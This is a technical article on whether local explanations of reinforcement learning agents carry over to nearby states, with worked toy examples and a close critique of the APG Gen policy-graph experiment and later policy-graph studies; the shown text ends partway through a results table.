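# Whether local explanations of a reinforcement learning policy hold in nearby states, and how this is tested

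## What it means for an explanation to hold in a nearby state

A local explanation of a reinforcement learning policy explains why a trained agent chose its action in one particular state. It may be a heat map over a game screen, a ranking of sensor readings, a short rule, or an example of a change that would have led the agent to act differently. Developers use these explanations to debug agents and to decide how far to trust them. People usually apply an explanation beyond the state it came from. Someone who learns that a driving agent braked because of the car in front will expect the car in front to matter a second later, and on similar stretches of road. Whether they are right depends on the policy, the form of the explanation and what "similar" means.

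*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a paper on classifiers, treats interpretability in terms of how often people believe they can predict a model's behaviour and how accurate those predictions are. A reader who applies a local explanation too broadly will often believe they can predict the model, but will predict it inaccurately. Few studies directly test whether an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent's action holds in other states. Many of the available tools, and most of the theory, come from research on classifiers and regression models.

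### States, actions, policies and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. A state is one possible configuration of the environment, such as the positions and speeds of everything in a game, and usually consists of a list of features. An action is a move available to the agent. After the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. In some problems the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation.

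A policy, written π, is the function by which the agent picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives a probability for every action. Training pushes the policy towards high reward over the long run, and two functions measure this. The value function V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define this total as a discounted sum, which written out term by term is

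$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over chance, r₀ is the reward for taking a in s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow under the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent with good estimates of Q can simply take the action with the highest estimate. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy or the values, and nobody can read the reason for an action off the network's parameters, which is why researchers build explanations after training.

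A toy policy can show most of the difficulties. The state has two features, x and y. The agent computes the score f(x, y) = xy and moves right if the score is positive and left otherwise. Each feature's influence depends on the other's value, as is common in trained networks.

### The forms a local explanation takes

An attribution gives each feature a number that is meant to measure how much the feature influenced this decision. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. For the toy policy, the gradient is (y, x). At the state A = (1, 2) it is (2, 1), so a small change in x moves the score twice as much as an equal change in y.

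When the state is an image, researchers show the attribution as a heat map called a saliency map, where bright areas mark the pixels or objects judged to have mattered most to the choice. One common technique blurs a small patch of the screen and records how much the agent's output changes; another traces the gradient back through the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and counts 32 works that apply saliency maps to agents, 13 that apply Shapley values, three that apply the LIME method and five that generate counterfactual states.

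*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted Shapley values from cooperative game theory to machine learning under the name SHAP. The claim in a SHAP explanation is that each feature accounts for a stated share of the gap between the model's average output and its output for this input. The shares are computed by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one shifts the expected output, and averaging those shifts over every possible order. If x and y are independent and average zero, revealing x first at A leaves the expected score at 0, because y still averages zero, and then revealing y raises it to 2. In the opposite order, x gets the 2, so each feature's average share is 1. The gradient at the same state was (2, 1). Both results are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, while SHAP divides up a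 total.

A surrogate is a simple model that is claimed to give about the same output as the policy close to one state. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for classifiers. LIME makes many altered copies of the input x and queries the model on each. It gives each copy z the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and fits a linear model with few terms to the weighted results. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For the toy policy at A, the linear surrogate is 2x + y − 2. Its slopes are those of the gradient, and it matches the score exactly at A. A linear fit to samples spread symmetrically around A would give the same surrogate.

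Some explanations have no numbers for individual features. A feature set is a bare list, with the claim that these features mattered to the choice and the others did not. A rule adds conditions, and its claim is that the agent acts the same way in nearly every state that meets them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced rules of this kind for classifiers as "sufficient" conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the requirement as

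$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid A(x')=1\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where A(x′) = 1 means that x′ satisfies the rule, f is the model's decision and δ is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate. A rule also has a coverage, the share of states that satisfy it. "If x > 0 and y > 0, the agent moves right" has no exceptions in the toy policy, and it covers a quarter of the states if all four combinations of signs are equally common.

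The remaining form, the counterfactual, is a changed state with the claim that the change would have been enough to alter the action. The nearest one to A is (0, 2), where x is lower by 1 and the score falls to zero, so the agent moves left. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that if a counterfactual is truly the nearest, every closer state must have the same label as the original. The toy agent therefore moves right in every state less than 1 unit from A. They also note that practical algorithms only search for some close state with a different label. That state may not be the closest, so it guarantees nothing about the states in between.

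### Action, stability and reuse

A second state, B = (2, 1), is near A. People often use "robust" or "consistent" to describe an explanation without distinguishing between three separate questions about the two states.

Action invariance means that the policy takes the same action in the nearby state, which can be checked without computing an explanation. Explanation stability means that a new explanation computed in the nearby state resembles the first one. Explanation reuse means that the first explanation, unchanged, is still true of the policy in the nearby state. The table gives the figures for the toy policy, including a third state, D = (0.5, 0.5).

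| State | Score xy | Action | Fresh gradient | Score predicted by the surrogate from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 2) | 2 | right | (2, 1) | 2 |
| B = (2, 1) | 2 | right | (1, 2) | 3 |
| D = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | right | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The policy takes the same action at A and B, but the ranking of the features reverses. A user who applies A's gradient at B will believe that x matters twice as much as y when the opposite is true. The surrogate from A predicts a score of 3 at B, where the true score is 2, but it still gives the correct action because both scores are positive. At D it predicts a negative score and hence a move to the left, although the policy also moves right at D. An explanation can therefore lead to the correct action in a nearby state and still give the wrong score or the wrong order of importance.

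An explanation holds in a nearby state if it can be reused there. The other two properties are only partial evidence of this, since either can be present when the explanation doesn't hold, or absent when it does. If the toy policy used the score x + y instead, the score's gradient would be (1, 1) everywhere, and a linear surrogate from any state would be exact in every other. Explanations would then carry over even between two states on opposite sides of the line x + y = 0, where the action changes.

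Stability is also an unreliable measure of whether an explanation holds in a nearby state. Günther and colleagues consider an "explanation" that highlights the largest coordinate of the input. Small changes to the input rarely alter it, so it would score well on stability even though it does not depend on the model. An explanation can also remain true in a nearby state where the method returns a different one, because several rules can be valid for the same state. For example, a search started at A may return "x > 0 and y > 0", and a search started at B may return "x > 1 and y > 0.5", but the first rule is still true at B.

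Whether an explanation holds in a nearby state also depends on its form. Between A and B, the Shapley values carry over, since each feature again accounts for 1, but the gradient does not. The counterfactual also fails, because lowering x by 1 at B leads to (1, 1), where the agent still moves right. A finding that a policy's explanations do or do not hold nearby is therefore incomplete unless the form of explanation is specified.

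Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, keep reuse and stability apart in their formulas, though for regression models and classifiers and not for agents. Their measure of reuse is neighbourhood fidelity,

$$F(f,g,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\left[\big(g(x')-f(x')\big)^2\right]$$

Here g is the surrogate fitted at x, f is the model, and x′ is a random input from the neighbourhood N_x. A low number means good fidelity. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) calls x the "source" point, where the explanation is computed, and x′ the "target" point, where it is tested. A separate stability score compares the explanations computed at x and x′.

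If the neighbourhood shrinks to x alone, the formula measures only how well the explanation fits the point it came from. Plumb and colleagues call this point fidelity and report it alongside neighbourhood fidelity, while noting the objection that it can mislead because it ignores generalisation across the neighbourhood. In the toy policy, the true score and the surrogate from A differ by exactly (x − 1)(y − 2), which is zero at A, so point fidelity is perfect. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each feature of A, neighbourhood fidelity is σ⁴. That is 0.0001 for σ = 0.1, which most users would accept, and 1 for σ = 1, which is half the score at A.

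An explanation can fit its own point closely but fit a neighbouring point badly. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022) reports the error of each explanation at its own point and the error when the nearest neighbour's explanation is used instead, which it calls "generalized infidelity". The paper studies models that judge how far apart two inputs are, so its evidence on policies is indirect. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, a variant of LIME named JSLIME had the lowest error of five methods at its own points, 0.026. With a neighbour's explanation its error rose to 1.208, the highest of the four methods that could be compared this way. The error of a method restricted to a proper distance measure rose from 0.100 to 0.676. The paper suggests that JSLIME, the more flexible of the two, overfitted the single points. On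 a larger dataset of medical spending, JSLIME's error rose from 0.016 to 0.150 but remained second best, so a method that fits its own points closely does not always perform worst at neighbouring ones.

No general theorem guarantees that an explanation of one state holds even a short distance away. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. They prove that a gradient at one point is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function with bounded output. Their intuition is a function that looks linear from afar but has tiny, steep wiggles. Its gradient at a point reflects the wiggle there and doesn't indicate how the function behaves elsewhere, however close. Gradients become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small, or if the explanation comes with an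 assurance that it is valid throughout a region. The toy policy's curvature is known, so the surrogate from A errs by at most r²/2 within distance r, but users of a deep network seldom have such a bound.

### What counts as near

All of this assumes a definition of which states are neighbours. In most environments the right definition is not obvious, though it looks obvious when states have only two features and can be plotted on a plane.

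Nearness is usually measured as distance in feature values. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) draws a sphere of chosen radius around the input and measures how often the surrogate and the classifier agree inside it. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the surrogates that LIME produced partly reflected the global shape of the classifier's boundary, which reduced local agreement. The result therefore depends on the radius. It also depends on the units, because recording y in centimetres instead of metres would put B a hundred times further from A in that direction. Plumb and colleagues settle the choice of units by convention, rescaling every input to the same variance before they add noise.

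Distance makes little sense when features are labels, such as the colour of a key or the name of a destination, so the natural neighbours of a state are those that differ from it in a single feature. *STACHE* (2025) similarly links states to their immediate neighbours, then collects the connected set around a starting state in which the policy's action does not change. This set is the starting state's robustness region. It may contain states that the agent would never reach by continuing from the starting state.

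Two states can also be near in time, meaning that the agent gets from one to the other in a few steps, or near in the sense that the policy is likely to do similar things from them onwards. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closest to these two ideas. It groups states by the policy's dynamics, meaning the transitions between states and the paths the agent follows with high probability, and contrasts this with methods that group states by the action taken or by formulas over their features.

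Finally, people judge nearness by meaning. A game screen and its mirror image may differ in most of their pixels, but a player sees the same situation with left and right swapped. The sensible action also switches sides, so the player expects the reason ("because the ball is coming") to stay the same and the action to change.

These notions of nearness can differ even in very small problems. In Taxi, a standard test environment, an agent drives a cab around a grid, collects a passenger at one of four marked stands and drops them off at another. The state consists of the cab's position, the passenger's location and the destination. If the passenger is waiting at stand Y and the destination is stand G, changing only the destination gives a state that differs in one feature, so the two states are immediate neighbours in features. They are not near in time, because the destination stays fixed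 during an episode and the agent never moves from one state to the other. Picking up the passenger also changes one feature, but it takes a single step, so the states before and after are close in both features and time. The explanation should still change completely, because the route depends on the passenger's location before the pickup and on the destination afterwards.

### What sequential decisions add

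An agent's actions help determine its next state, whereas a classifier does not control the source of its inputs. The agent's actions therefore also affect which states people will want to reuse an explanation in. Qing and colleagues make a related criticism of surveys of explainable reinforcement learning, which borrow their categories from work on prediction from data even though an agent interacts with its environment to maximise reward.

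Suppose that in the toy policy each move to the right raises x by 1 and leaves y unchanged. Starting from A = (1, 2), the agent then passes through (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, 2) and so on, and never reaches B or D. The surrogate from A errs by (x − 1)(y − 2), which is zero whenever y = 2, so it predicts every score on the agent's path exactly. A test on recorded play would find no errors, while a test on random points around A would find some, including a wrong action at D. Both results are correct for the states they cover. Recorded play would also hide a change in which feature matters more. At (3, 2) the gradient is (2, 3), so y now matters more than x, but the surrogate's predictions stay exact because y never varies. Moving the agent off its path, or retraining it so that it wandered more, would reveal the change.

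A surrogate's error at one step can also affect later steps. If a surrogate took control and moved left at D, it would reach a state that the original policy would not have visited from there, and the surrogate may not have been tested in that state. Partly for this reason, researchers often measure fidelity on whole runs. According to Cheng and colleagues, the common method is to remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. This shows whether the marked items matter to the reward over a run, but not whether the explanation of one action would have been true a few steps later.

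An explanation of an agent's choice may also concern the future instead of the present state. Saulières divides explanations of single actions into those about feature importance and those about expected outcomes, such as the reward or the states likely to follow. Saliency maps can be divided in a similar way, since researchers compute one map for the policy and another for the value function, and the two may change differently from state to state. Suppose the toy agent estimates Q = 10x for moving left and Q = 10x + xy for moving right. It still moves right exactly when xy is positive. At A the value of the state is 12 and its gradient is (12, 1); at B the value is 22 and the gradient is (11, 2). The conclusion that x dominates the expected reward holds in both states, but the conclusion that x matters more than y to the choice between left and right holds only at A.

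## Predicting which features matter in states left out

A researcher can test whether explanations carry over to other states by hiding some states from the explanation method, building explanations from the rest, and checking what they imply about the hidden ones. Machine-learning researchers routinely test predictive models this way. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) applies this test to explanations of a policy and calls it "local explanation generalization". Each explanation is a feature set, which only lists the features that matter in a state. The experiment measures how accurate these lists are when the method has seen only some of the states.

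### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso's method first summarises the whole policy as an Abstract Policy Graph, then uses the graph to explain single states. Each node is an abstract state, a set of ordinary states that the agent treats alike. Each edge is an action, with the probability that it leads from one set to another. A reader can find the agent's current state in the graph and follow the edges to see what the agent is likely to do next.

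Two states count as alike if the agent's distribution of actions is about the same from both, now and at every later step. In a deterministic environment, the agent takes the same sequence of actions from every state in a set of alike states. In a stochastic environment, the graph uses the average transition probability over the set, under the assumption that the next set depends only on the current one.

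Checking this definition directly would require knowing where the agent goes from every state. Topin and Veloso use the value function V(s) as a substitute. Two states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. This rule of thumb can fail, because an agent may be three steps from its goal in two different places and need different actions in each.

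### How APG Gen builds the graph

The algorithm, APG Gen, needs a deterministic policy, its value function and a sample of transitions. Each transition records a state, the action taken and the state that followed. The features must be binary, so a user with other kinds of features has to convert them first. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Discard every transition whose action differs from the one the current policy would take. Such transitions may remain from earlier in training.
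2. Sort the rest by action, with one set for each action.
3. Compute the importance of every feature within every set.
4. Find the largest importance in any set, ignoring its sign. If it is greater than a threshold ε, split that set in two by the value of that feature, and recompute the importances in both halves.
5. Repeat the fourth step until no importance is greater than ε. The remaining sets are the abstract states.

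The importance of a feature f comes from an existing statistic, the Feature Importance Ranking Measure:

$$I_f=(q_{f0}-q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here q_f0 is the average value V(s) of the states in the set where f is 0, and q_f1 is the average where f is 1. p_f0 and p_f1 are the shares of the set with f = 0 and f = 1. The importance I_f is zero if f is the same throughout the set or if the two averages are equal. The square root is at most ½, when the set divides evenly, so the size of I_f never exceeds half the difference between the two averages.

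Once the sets are final, the algorithm computes the share of transitions in each set that lead to each of the other sets and uses these shares as the edge probabilities. The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions and at most quadratically with the number of features.

The explanation of a state is the list of features on which APG Gen split to create that state's set. A state from outside the sample belongs to the set if the policy takes the same action there and the listed features have the same values. To explain such a state, a user gets the policy's action, follows the splits and reads off the list. The method returns a list for any state whose action occurs in the sample, no matter how much the state differs from the sampled ones.

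### A case with four items

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen in PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task they designed for the test. The agent has to produce a target item, and making some items requires others. The state has one binary feature per item, which is 1 if the agent has the item. Each action is an attempt to make one item, so a4 is an attempt to make item 4. An attempt has no effect if the agent already has the item or lacks a prerequisite. A successful attempt normally uses up the prerequisites, but each may be kept, with a probability set by the parameter ρ. Every step has a reward of −1 except the one that produces the target, which ends the episode.

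The paper gives the full rules of an instance with four items, in which ρ is 0 and the target is item 1. Items 1 and 2 both require items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. No item requires item 2, so it is useless. In state 0010, the agent has only item 3. If the agent starts with nothing, the best plan is a4, a3, a4, a1, because making item 3 uses up the first item 4. These rules determine the values of the eight non-terminal states.

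| States | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0100 | a4 | −3 |
| 0001, 0101 | a3 | −2 |
| 0010, 0110 | a4 | −1 |
| 0011, 0111 | a1 | 0 |

The agent chooses a4 in four states. If the sample contains all of them, the averages for feature 3 are −3 and −1, which differ by 2, so its importance has size 2 × ½ = 1. The averages for feature 2 are both −2, so its importance is 0. With a threshold below 1, APG Gen splits the a4 states on feature 3 and stops. The resulting graph has one abstract state for each row of the table, with edges from each row to the next.

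Now leave 0110 out of the sample. Two of the three remaining a4 states have feature 3 equal to 0, and two have feature 2 equal to 0, so the square root is the same for both features:

$$|I_3|=|-3+1|\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 0.94,\qquad |I_2|=|-2+3|\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 0.47$$

Feature 2 now seems to matter a little, because the only sampled a4 state with item 2 happens to have a low value. With ε = 0.5, APG Gen splits only on feature 3. After that split, feature 2 has zero importance within each half, so a lower threshold would give the same result. The policy chooses a4 in the hidden state, 0110, and item 3 is present, so the state is grouped with 0010 and receives the explanation "feature 3". This is correct about features 2 and 3, since removing item 3 would lower the value from −1 to −3 and removing item 2 would not change it.

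The outcome depends on which states are missing. Suppose 0000 is hidden too. The two remaining a4 states, 0010 and 0100, differ in both feature 2 and feature 3, so the two features tie with an importance of 1 each. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of feature 2, it lists feature 2 and omits feature 3 for all four a4 states, including the hidden ones. Each hidden state differs from each sampled state in only one feature, so a wrong split can make an explanation wrong even at the shortest possible distance.

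The paper's experiments use ε = 1, the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions in PrereqWorld. At that threshold APG Gen doesn't split the a4 states, because it splits only when the highest importance is greater than ε. The highest importance is 0.94 with 0110 hidden and exactly 1 with all four states present. The a4 states therefore form a single abstract state with no listed features. The graph gives a3 and a1 a probability of ½ each as the next action, although the next action from each of the four states is certain.

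Topin and Veloso justify the threshold by describing the importance as the expected change in value when a feature switches from 0 to 1. Their formula gives at most half that change. For example, gaining item 3 raises the value by 2, but feature 3 has an importance of only 1. If their code compared the plain difference between the averages with ε, it would handle this case correctly, since feature 3 would score 2 and feature 2 would score 1. However, their pseudocode includes the square root.

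### The experiment with hidden states

The experiment used instances with 15 items, which gives 32,768 states. Half of these are non-terminal, because the episode ends as soon as the agent has item 1. A program drew the prerequisites at random, so that finishing the task took between 27 and 33 actions on average. Topin and Veloso computed the policy and its values by value iteration, which updates the value of every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. They then generated runs from random starting states until the sample contained the required share of the non-terminal states.

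The researchers generated 100 instances for each share of non-terminal states sampled, and evaluated the explanations in 1,000 states of each instance. APG Gen classified every feature in every state as important or not, and its score was the proportion of correct classifications. With 10% of the non-terminal states sampled (about 1,640 states), over 93% of the classifications were correct. With 80% sampled, 98.7% were correct in both deterministic and stochastic instances.

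Topin and Veloso take the results as a sign that the method identifies real patterns in the policy. They suspect that the remaining errors come from the greedy order of splits. APG Gen always splits on the feature with the highest importance at that moment and never revises the choice, so a wrong feature chosen early goes onto the list of every state below the split. The tie between features 2 and 3 is a small example.

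### What counts as the right answer

A classification is correct if it agrees with a "ground truth", but Topin and Veloso do not state in the paper how they computed this. Several reasonable definitions give different results even in the four-item case. The table applies three of them to the state 0110. It leaves out feature 1 because changing it ends the episode.

| A feature is important if ... | Important features in 0110 |
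|---|---|
| APG Gen splits on it when given every state, with ε = 0.5 | 3 |
| changing it changes the policy's action | 4 |
| changing it changes the value | 3 and 4 |

APG Gen can't list feature 4 for this state. It sorts transitions by action before it computes importance, and the agent never attempts item 4 when it already has one. Feature 4 is therefore 0 in every a4 state and has no importance within that set. But feature 4 determines the action here, because the agent would make item 1 instead if it had item 4. The paper describes the agent as "oblivious" to changes in unlisted features as long as the listed ones keep their values, which is false of feature 4 in this state.

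The paper may have used fuller lists than its pseudocode produces. In an example with eight items, it describes one abstract state as all the states with items 2 and 3, the prerequisites of the target in that instance. The agent attempts the target only when it has both items, so neither feature varies within the set. Neither could therefore have caused a split, and the description must come from some further step.

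The meaning of the 93% depends on how Topin and Veloso defined the ground truth. If they used the output of APG Gen on the full set of states, the experiment shows that a partial sample gives nearly the same explanations as a complete one, but both could still be wrong about the policy. If they changed features and observed the policy, the experiment tests whether the explanations are true.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain. APG Gen derives its importances from the value function, so apart from the initial sorting by action, its lists concern expected reward. But someone who asks why the agent is making item 4 in state 0110 is asking about its behaviour, and the obvious answer is that the agent has no item 4.

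*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a measure that fits this question, permutation importance. It shuffles the values of one feature across observations, keeps the other features fixed and records how the policy's choice of action changes. It can also be calculated for individual states. For 0110, it would identify feature 4 as important, because no change to feature 2 or 3 alters the action there.

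### How much the accuracy figures show

These figures are hard to interpret because Topin and Veloso give no baseline and do not report how many features were important in a typical state. If one of the 15 features were important on average, a method that classified every feature as unimportant would be right 93.3% of the time. With two important features it would be right 86.7% of the time, and with three, 80%. At least one classification may also have been trivial, because Feature 1 is 0 in every non-terminal state and so APG Gen never lists it.

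Accuracy per feature can make the lists seem better than they are, because a user reads the whole list. With 15 features, 93% accuracy means about one mistake per state, and 98.7% means about one mistake in every five states. The mistakes may be concentrated in a few badly split sets, leaving most lists entirely correct, or spread over nearly all the sets.

The paper also doesn't state whether the 1,000 evaluated states excluded those in the sample. If they were selected at random from all non-terminal states, 80% of them would have been in the sample in the condition where the method did best. If the method made no mistakes on those states, an overall accuracy of 98.7% would mean 93.5% on the states left out. The same calculation for the 10% condition gives about 92%. Nearly all of the apparent improvement from a larger sample could thus come from testing the method on more states that were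 in the sample.

Even if every evaluated state was hidden, most of them were probably very close to a sampled one. Each non-terminal state has 14 non-terminal neighbours that differ from it in one feature. In a uniform random sample of 10%, the chance that at least one of these neighbours is present is

$$1-0.9^{14}\approx 0.77$$

Another 91 states differ from each hidden state in two features. Almost every hidden state with no closer sampled state would have one among these 91. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes.

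| Share of states in the sample | Nearest sampled state one feature away | Two features away | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 77% | 23% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 13% | 52% | 35% |

The experiment therefore mainly tests whether explanations hold in states near the sampled ones. The small share of states in the sample is not evidence that they also hold in distant states. The table's figures are approximate for this experiment because the actual sample came from runs of the policy. Successive states in a run resemble each other, so the sample may have clustered along the agent's usual routes and left other states further away than the table implies.

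The setting was favourable in other respects. Value iteration gives exact values for an optimal policy, and the rules of PrereqWorld refer to the same binary features as the explanations. A neural network only estimates the values, and its errors could make an irrelevant feature look important, much as the missing state did for feature 2. For continuous features such as speed, someone would first have to choose cut-off points. APG Gen accepts any value function, including one learned by a network, but this experiment did not use a network.

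### A stronger version of the test

The design is worth repeating, and most of its weaknesses are easy to correct. A new study could define a feature as important in a state if changing it changes the policy's action. In a 15-item instance, this takes one query for the original state and 14 for the altered ones, so checking 1,000 hidden states requires 15,000 queries, a small computation. The study would exclude every sampled state from the evaluation and report both the share of important features that the method found and the share of listed features that were important. A method that lists nothing would then get no credit for the features it missed.

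Accuracy should be reported separately for each distance, counted in features, between the hidden state and the nearest sampled state. A 10% sample would give results only at distances of one and two, whereas a 1% sample would also give many results at three. Another option is to hide a whole region by removing a state and every non-terminal state within two features of it. This removes 106 states and leaves the nearest sampled state three features from the centre.

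The most informative addition would be a baseline that reuses explanations by copying them. For each hidden state, it would find the nearest sampled state where the policy takes the same action and use that state's list unchanged. If copying were as accurate as APG Gen, the results would reflect how close the states are, and the splits would have contributed little. If APG Gen remained accurate at distances where copying failed, that would be good evidence that it had found a pattern in the policy. In the four-item case, the two methods do equally well, because the list for 0010 is also right for 0110 under each of the three definitions of importance.

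### Later work on policy graphs

No later study appears to have repeated the test of feature importance in left-out states. Researchers have kept developing policy graphs but have mostly measured whether a graph reproduces the agent's actions or its success at the task.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, used a method close to the copying baseline. They worked with Cartpole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and described its states by predicates such as "pole falling left". Some states never occurred in the 2,000 runs they recorded of each agent, so they changed the algorithm to answer questions about unknown states by searching the graph for similar ones.

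Climent and colleagues checked the graph by letting it control the cart. It succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the original agents. The graph was noticeably more likely to fail between about steps 25 and 50, which they attribute to the simplified description of the states. These success rates combine known and unknown states, so they don't show how often an answer borrowed from a similar state was right.

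An earlier version of the same graph failed in a large share of runs. Its ten predicates could not describe a pole that leaned to one side but stayed stable because the cart was moving, a situation the agent had learned to handle. Adding two predicates solved the problem. Any test on hidden states also depends on the chosen features, since two states may look identical in those features and still need different explanations.

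In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) compared APG Gen with their own method, CAPS, which groups states with a clustering algorithm and labels each group in ordinary language. They measured fidelity, which the paper defines as the share of the agent's actions that match those in the graph. The tests simulated about 2,000 steps in each of five small environments, and the results were averaged over ten graphs. CAPS matched or exceeded APG Gen's fidelity in every environment except Cliffworld. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy there was deterministic enough for APG Gen to memorise pairs of states and actions without losing fidelity. Scoring states outside the sample separately would have shown how much of APG Gen's result came from memorisation.

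*ReShap* (2026), which builds interpretable substitutes for trained policies, still uses the same measure, scoring each substitute by how often it picks the original policy's action. An explanation can score high and still make wrong claims about features. APG Gen first sorts its sample by action, so for a deterministic policy it gives the right action in every sampled state, regardless of which features it lists. In the four-item case with ε = 1, it would score 100% on the sampled states while listing no features for any of the a4 states.

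*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules that describe an agent's behaviour and computes how relevant each feature is to each action. In one domain, the predicate "good_shelf" was critical to the "load" action, though its average importance over the whole policy was much lower. This supports APG Gen's decision to treat each action separately. It also suggests that an explanation is less likely to hold in a state where the agent acts differently. However, relevance is measured for each action as a whole, so the results do not show whether an explanation of one state is correct in another.

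*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares neighbouring states and reports that importances from a learned causal model varied 82% less across them, on average, than random attributions did. This result concerns the stability of explanations, and random attributions are a weak baseline. The importances also measure how strongly each feature affects the next state of the environment, so they can stay constant while the features that determine the policy's action change.

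To reuse an explanation from a policy graph, a person must also recognise which abstract state a new situation belongs to. Liu and colleagues tested this with 163 online workers, using Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The workers saw one frame, looked for the matching node in a graph, and then predicted the agent's next action. One of the 39 workers who received APG Gen's graph, which had no verbal labels, found the right node. Everyone was given the correct node before predicting the action, but only 28% of the APG Gen group predicted it correctly. With CAPS's labelled graph, 36 of 46 workers found the node and 87% predicted the action correctly.

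## Explanations built to cover many states, tested on recorded play and on people

An explanation can also cover a whole set of states from the start. Abstract Policy Graphs, for example, give one explanation for states that the agent treats alike. Such an explanation is supposed to be true throughout its set, so a test has to measure both how many states it covers and how often it is right in them.

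For a rule that predicts action a whenever condition A holds, these are two ratios over a collection of test states S:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\#\{s\in S: A(s)\}}{\#S},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\#\{s\in S: A(s)\text{ and }\pi(s)=a\}}{\#\{s\in S: A(s)\}}$$

Removing conditions from a rule makes it apply to more states, but usually also adds exceptions. For example, among 1,000 states, a wide rule that covers 90% of them at 80% accuracy applies to 900 states and is wrong in 180, while a narrow rule that covers 30% at 99% accuracy applies to 300 and is wrong in 3.

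| | Wide rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 720 | 297 |
| Wrong predictions | 180 | 3 |
| No prediction | 100 | 700 |
| Chance that ten predictions in a row are all right | 11% | 90% |

The last row assumes that mistakes are independent. Which rule is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a correct prediction scores 1 point, no prediction scores 0 and a wrong prediction loses c points, the wide rule scores 720 − 180c and the narrow rule 297 − 3c. The narrow rule is better once c is greater than about 2.4. Someone who has to predict the action in every state must guess wherever the rule doesn't apply. The narrow rule then leads to more correct predictions if more than 70.5% of the guesses are correct, which is possible when the agent repeats one action most of the time.

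The wide rule's 80% is also an average, and its accuracy can vary widely between states. Suppose the narrow rule's 300 states are among the wide rule's 900, and both rules predict the same action in those 300. The wide rule is then right in 99% of them but in only 423 (70.5%) of the other 600. A user who knows only the average cannot tell how far to trust the rule in a particular state.

### Turning written explanations into rules

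Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured coverage and accuracy for explanations in ordinary language. Their system answers questions such as "When will you do this action?" with a list of conditions, each of which describes some features as low, medium or high. Readers may assume that the action follows whenever a condition holds. The researchers tested this assumption by converting the text into rules:

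1. Record the states and actions of a trained agent for about 10,000 steps.
2. Divide the values of each feature into levels. In the main version, a small decision tree that predicts the action from that one feature supplies the cut-off points.
3. For each action, cluster the states in which the agent took it. In each cluster, keep the most common combinations of levels until they make up a chosen share of the cluster.
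4. Find the features that have the same level in every combination kept. These features and their levels form a condition.
5. Give each rule a weight, for example the share of states meeting its condition in which the agent took that action. If rules for different actions match the same state, the action with the highest total weight wins.

Some states match no rule. The system assigns these the action of the rule with the nearest condition, so the reported accuracy also depends on applying rules to states they don't cover.

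The share of each cluster kept in the third step controls the trade-off. The table gives averages over several settings and four environments. For each action, F1 combines how often the rules predict it when the agent chose it (recall) with how often the agent chose it when the rules predict it (precision).

| Share of each cluster kept | States matched by no rule | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
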